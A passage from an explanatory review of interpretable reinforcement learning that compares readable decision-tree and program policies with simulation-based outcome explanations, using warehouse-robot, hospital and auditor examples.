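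For larger policies, software can do the proof. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Lunar Lander, in which the analyst asks whether the policy would ever push the spacecraft downwards when it is close to the ground. If the software proves that it wouldn't, the result holds for every state close to the ground. Small neural networks can be verified this way too, but the time needed rises steeply with their size.

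Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) note in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* that VIPER, a well-known method for turning networks into trees, produces trees with 1,000 nodes, which are better suited to systematic verification than to reading. Their own method, SYMPOL, trains small trees directly.

One of these trees revealed a flaw in an agent that consistently solved its task. The agent had to cross a room to a goal without stepping into lava, and neither the goal nor the lava moved during training. The tree showed that the agent had learned only to follow the wall and avoid lava, with no rule for finding the goal. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. They then retrained it with random positions, and the new tree included rules for recognising the goal and walking into it.

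Simulated runs in the original room would not have revealed the problem. An analyst could have found it by simulating rooms with a different layout, but only after thinking of that test, and reading the tree suggested it.

### What the rule leaves out

The robot's tree gives its action in every state, but the risk of stranding also depends on the warehouse. If the short aisle were blocked a quarter as often, the risk there would also fall to a quarter, with no change to the tree.

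As Bekkemoen points out, reading a policy doesn't reveal its consequences, even for a very simple rule. One of Marton and colleagues' trees controls a toy car that has to climb out of a valley. The tree mostly accelerates the car in whichever direction it is already moving, which builds up speed. This strategy is easy to understand, but finding out how long the car takes to reach the top requires running the policy or working through the physics.

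### Are outcome explanations merely plausible?

Bekkemoen calls for more research on interpretable agents because they reflect an agent's actual behaviour, whereas post hoc methods create plausible explanations. Bekkemoen cites Cynthia Rudin, who asked in 2019 whether black-box models are needed at all in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. The concern is that an explanation that differs from the agent is wrong somewhere, and the reader usually can't tell where.

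This is a serious problem for surrogate models, which are readable copies of an opaque agent. Saulières counts 34 works that build surrogates and 54 that learn a readable policy directly. In Marton and colleagues' tests on balancing a pendulum, a neural network averaged a return of −191, while small trees copied from such networks averaged −1,251. Someone who read one of those trees to understand the network would be studying a much worse controller. Even a close copy can mislead over a long run. If a tree matches the network on 99% of decisions and its disagreements are independent, about 26% of 30-step runs will contain at least one decision the network wouldn't have made.

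A tree is a surrogate if the network still controls the robot and the tree only imitates the network. If the tree controls the robot, it is the policy, and the robot will make any mistakes the tree contains.

Simulated runs don't have this problem, because the real agent makes every decision in them. Wrong forecasts usually come from an inaccurate simulator, too few runs or, with logged data, poor coverage. These errors can be large, but replacing the agent with a tree doesn't remove them, because estimating how often the tree will strand the robot requires the same simulator or data.

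The objection still has some force, because simulated runs don't show why the agent chose an action and only cover the states they reach. If the robot speeds up whenever its battery sensor returns an error, 1,000 runs without a sensor error won't reveal it, but someone reading a decision tree could see the branch. Even a readable policy doesn't fully describe the robot's behaviour, though, because whether the robot gets stranded depends on the forklifts and the floor as well as the policy.

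### How well readable policies perform

Replacing a network with a tree can leave the agent's performance unchanged or make it much worse. Marton and colleagues' trees have 50.5 nodes on average, counting both questions and leaves. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, instead copy trained networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves and then prune them. The table shows some average returns from both studies, before any pruning.

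| Task | How the tree was made | Tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Trained directly | 500 | 500 |
| Getting past lava through a gap | Trained directly | 0.953 | 0.760 |
| Lunar Lander | Trained directly | −57 | 241 |
| Lunar Lander | Copied from a network | 233 | 149 |
| Running with a simulated robot | Copied from a network | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walking with a simulated robot | Copied from a network | 1,815 | 3,917 |

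The two Lunar Lander results seem to conflict. The directly trained tree fell far short of the return of 200 that counts as solving the game, while the copied tree reached it and even beat the network it was copied from. But that network was weak, and Ringer and Tokic suggest it may have been overfitted. The copied tree could also have up to 1,024 leaves, far too many to read.

Ringer and Tokic's most successful method for shortening such a tree runs the tree, counts how often each node is used and removes the least-used nodes. It then runs the shorter tree and keeps the change only if the return hasn't fallen too far. Otherwise, it splits the removed nodes into two halves and tries removing each half separately. On the pole-balancing task, the method reduced a tree from eight leaves to six without loss.

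In a version of Lunar Lander with continuous engine control, the average return was 237 for a tree with 1,024 leaves, 138 with 116 leaves, 206 with 32 and 168 with 31. These averages are noisy, with standard deviations from about 90 to 165. Choosing the small tree with the best average therefore partly selects for luck, and the chosen tree should be tested again on new runs.

This kind of pruning is also risky when failures are rare. Suppose one branch of the robot's tree handles an obstacle that appears on 1 trip in 1,000, and without that branch the robot gets stranded on those trips instead of completing the delivery. Each stranding lowers the return for that trip by about 30 points, so the average return falls by only 0.03. If the developer accepts any loss below 0.046, which is 1% of the original return of 4.60, the method will remove the branch. The developer should therefore check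 how often serious failures occur, separately from the average return.

Some of the best results for readable policies come from scheduling. In *Scheduling That Speaks*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) search for short programs that decide the order in which a factory's machines process jobs. At each step, the program applies one of five standard rules, such as doing the shortest task first. With 100 jobs and 20 machines, the programs' schedules were 1.02% longer than the best known ones. Schedules from a neural network using the same five rules were 7.06% longer, and those from the best of the neural methods that build or improve whole schedules were 1.70% longer. With 15 jobs and 15 machines, however, the programs' schedules were 9.14% longer than the best known ones, compared with 6.50% for the best neural method.

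After 100 practice episodes, which took about 50 seconds, the programs beat the neural network that took more than an hour to learn to choose among the same rules.

Language models can write readable policies too. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026), they wrote strategies for multi-agent settings as ordinary code, and the results were competitive with the baselines. A warehouse with a language-model dispatcher could ask the model to write a dispatching program, then run the program instead. This would only work for decisions that don't require reading free text.

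No single kind of policy is best for every task. Kohler and colleagues made about 40,000 small policies by copying neural networks. A tree offered the best balance of performance and simplicity in the video game Pong, and a small neural network did in Lunar Lander. None of the policies solved Seaquest, a game whose state the researchers describe with 180 numbers.

Bekkemoen also says that interpretable agents generalise better to new situations, but this advantage is now less certain. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) re-examines earlier comparisons with neural policies and finds that, in some cases, the gap came from factors the neural network experiments had not controlled for. An owner who expects conditions to change should test both kinds of policy under the new conditions.

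### Whether people can read them

There is little evidence that people understand these policies. Only 2 of the 18 studies of interpretable agents in Bekkemoen's review included a user study. Kohler and colleagues cite older studies in which people found decision trees easier to understand than models based on equations, but those studies were not about agents.

More recent work mostly relies on substitute measures rather than human readers. Ringer and Tokic count leaves, and say that user studies are still needed. Kohler and colleagues rewrite every policy as plain step-by-step Python code, then measure the time it takes to compute one action and the code's size in bytes. These two measures can rank policies differently, because a tree computes an action quickly by following only one path, but the code for the whole tree may be longer than the code for a small network.

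A short program can still be hard to read. One of Hu and colleagues' programs has only two tests and three possible results, but each test multiplies five measurements of the factory floor by weights such as 0.79 and −1.84, adds the products and a constant, and checks whether the total is above zero. A manager could follow the arithmetic and still have little idea which rule the program will pick on a busy morning. The owner can find out whether a policy is readable by asking operators what the agent will do in new situations.

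### What replacing an agent involves

Training an interpretable agent often takes little time. Marton and colleagues trained decision trees for a million steps in fast simulators in less than 30 seconds on average. Meaningful inputs, a simulator and permission to change the agent are harder to obtain.

A decision tree needs inputs that people can name, such as weight or distance. For Atari games, Kohler and colleagues used lists of the objects on the screen instead of pixels. If a camera image is the only input, a neural network may have to identify the objects first, and Bekkemoen points out that this network remains a black box.

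Copying a network into a tree works best with a simulator. The simplest method trains the tree on states that the network visited, so when the tree makes a small mistake, it can reach a state it has never seen and make a larger one. A method called DAgger lets the tree act, then trains it on the actions the network would have taken in the states the tree reached. Kohler and colleagues found that DAgger produced clearly better policies. But an owner who has a simulator and can query the network already has what is needed to produce an outcome explanation.

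The new agent also needs its own safety tests, and the staff have to learn how it behaves. If the existing agent belongs to another company, replacing it may not be possible.

### Matching the method to the situation

| Situation | Reasonable choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is already in use and performs well | Outcome explanation from a simulator or the agent's own records | Becomes outdated if conditions change |
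| The agent belongs to someone else | Outcome explanation from whatever access the owner allows | May miss situations that nobody recorded or tested |
| The question is about long-term results | Outcome explanation, even if the agent is readable | Needs a simulator or data |
| There is no simulator and the log has poor coverage | Readable policy that experts can check, with new data collected before wide use | The results remain largely unknown |
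| Failures are rare and grave | Both: a readable limit on what the agent may do, and simulations that search for failures | The limit depends on correct sensor readings |
| Someone must verify or edit the rule | Interpretable agent | May perform worse |
| The developer can retrain the agent but needs a neural network | Built-in explanation | The agent's expectations may be wrong |

A built-in explanation is a middle option for a developer who wants to keep a flexible network and also know what the agent expected. It doesn't provide a rule that anyone can read in full, and it can't replace a forecast of what the agent will do.

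Several rows often apply to the same agent. If it performs well but a regulator requires proof that it will never take a certain action, no number of successful runs will provide it. Even then, the owner may not have to replace the whole agent. Bekkemoen describes a design for self-driving cars in which a readable program assigns tasks to trained policies and can overrule them for safety. In the warehouse, a similar program could choose the route and stop the robot whenever a sensor detects a person, while a network steers.

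Using both methods makes most sense when failures are rare and serious. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure. A readable limit can rule out some failures in every state if the sensors work. The simulations can then test what the limit doesn't cover, such as a faulty sensor.

### A warehouse operator with a simulator

The operator's robot uses a network that always takes the short aisle and works well enough that nobody wants to replace it. The operator should therefore start with simulated runs and sort them by load. In the calibration example, the 5% risk of stranding is an average of 2% with light parcels and 14% with heavy ones, which make up a quarter of trips.

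If the aisle is blocked equally often with both loads, its expected return is 5.44 for light parcels and 2.08 for heavy ones. The long route's return is 4.42. If that figure also holds for heavy parcels, the long route is better for them. The operator can add one readable rule that overrides the network's choice and sends heavy parcels that way. This would raise the average return from 4.60 to about 5.2 and reduce the risk of stranding from 5% to 2%.

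Before using the rule, the operator should simulate it together with the network, because the network would still do the driving and may have had little training on the long route with a heavy parcel. Replacing the network entirely would be worth considering only if someone needed to verify or edit the rest of the policy.

### A hospital with only clinicians' records

A hospital wants software that recommends treatments, but it has no simulator, only records of what its clinicians did. Using these records to forecast how a new policy would perform is risky because they omit some causes and have gaps in coverage.

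A readable policy is the better starting point. Bekkemoen describes two methods, INTERPOLE and POETREE, that learn readable models of experts' decisions from records alone. POETREE's decision trees describe what clinicians tend to do, which isn't necessarily what works best, but the clinicians can check them. If a doctor objects that a tree ignores something important, such as how alert the patient was, the hospital may have found a cause that is missing from its records.

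The hospital can then propose changes to the tree and count, for each leaf, how many recorded patients in the same situation received the recommended treatment. Suppose the new tree has eight leaves, and the count is at least 200 for five of them but fewer than 20 for the other three. The hospital could leave those three decisions to its doctors.

The readable tree doesn't correct for causes missing from the data, so a forecast based on even 200 patients may be misleading. The hospital would need a carefully supervised trial before claiming that the policy saves lives. If it already had a good simulator of the disease, it could rely much more on outcome explanations.

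### An auditor with only recorded runs

The auditor can't query, retrain or simulate the agent, so the only direct evidence is how often each outcome followed each action. The auditor should report those frequencies with the number of cases behind them. Suppose only 12 recorded trips through the short aisle carried heavy parcels, and none ended in a stranding. The risk for heavy parcels could still be as high as about 22%. If it were 14%, there would be a 16% chance of seeing no strandings in 12 trips.

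The auditor could fit a decision tree to the recorded actions to help decide what to investigate. If the tree splits on parcel weight, for example, the auditor should check whether outcomes also differ by weight. The tree would be a surrogate for the agent, so it can't prove what the agent does in situations that weren't recorded.

The auditor is in a better position if the owner says the robot runs on a readable policy and provides that policy. The auditor can then check the policy against the recorded actions. If all the actions match, the auditor still needs evidence that the robot runs this policy, such as a supervised test in situations the auditor chooses.
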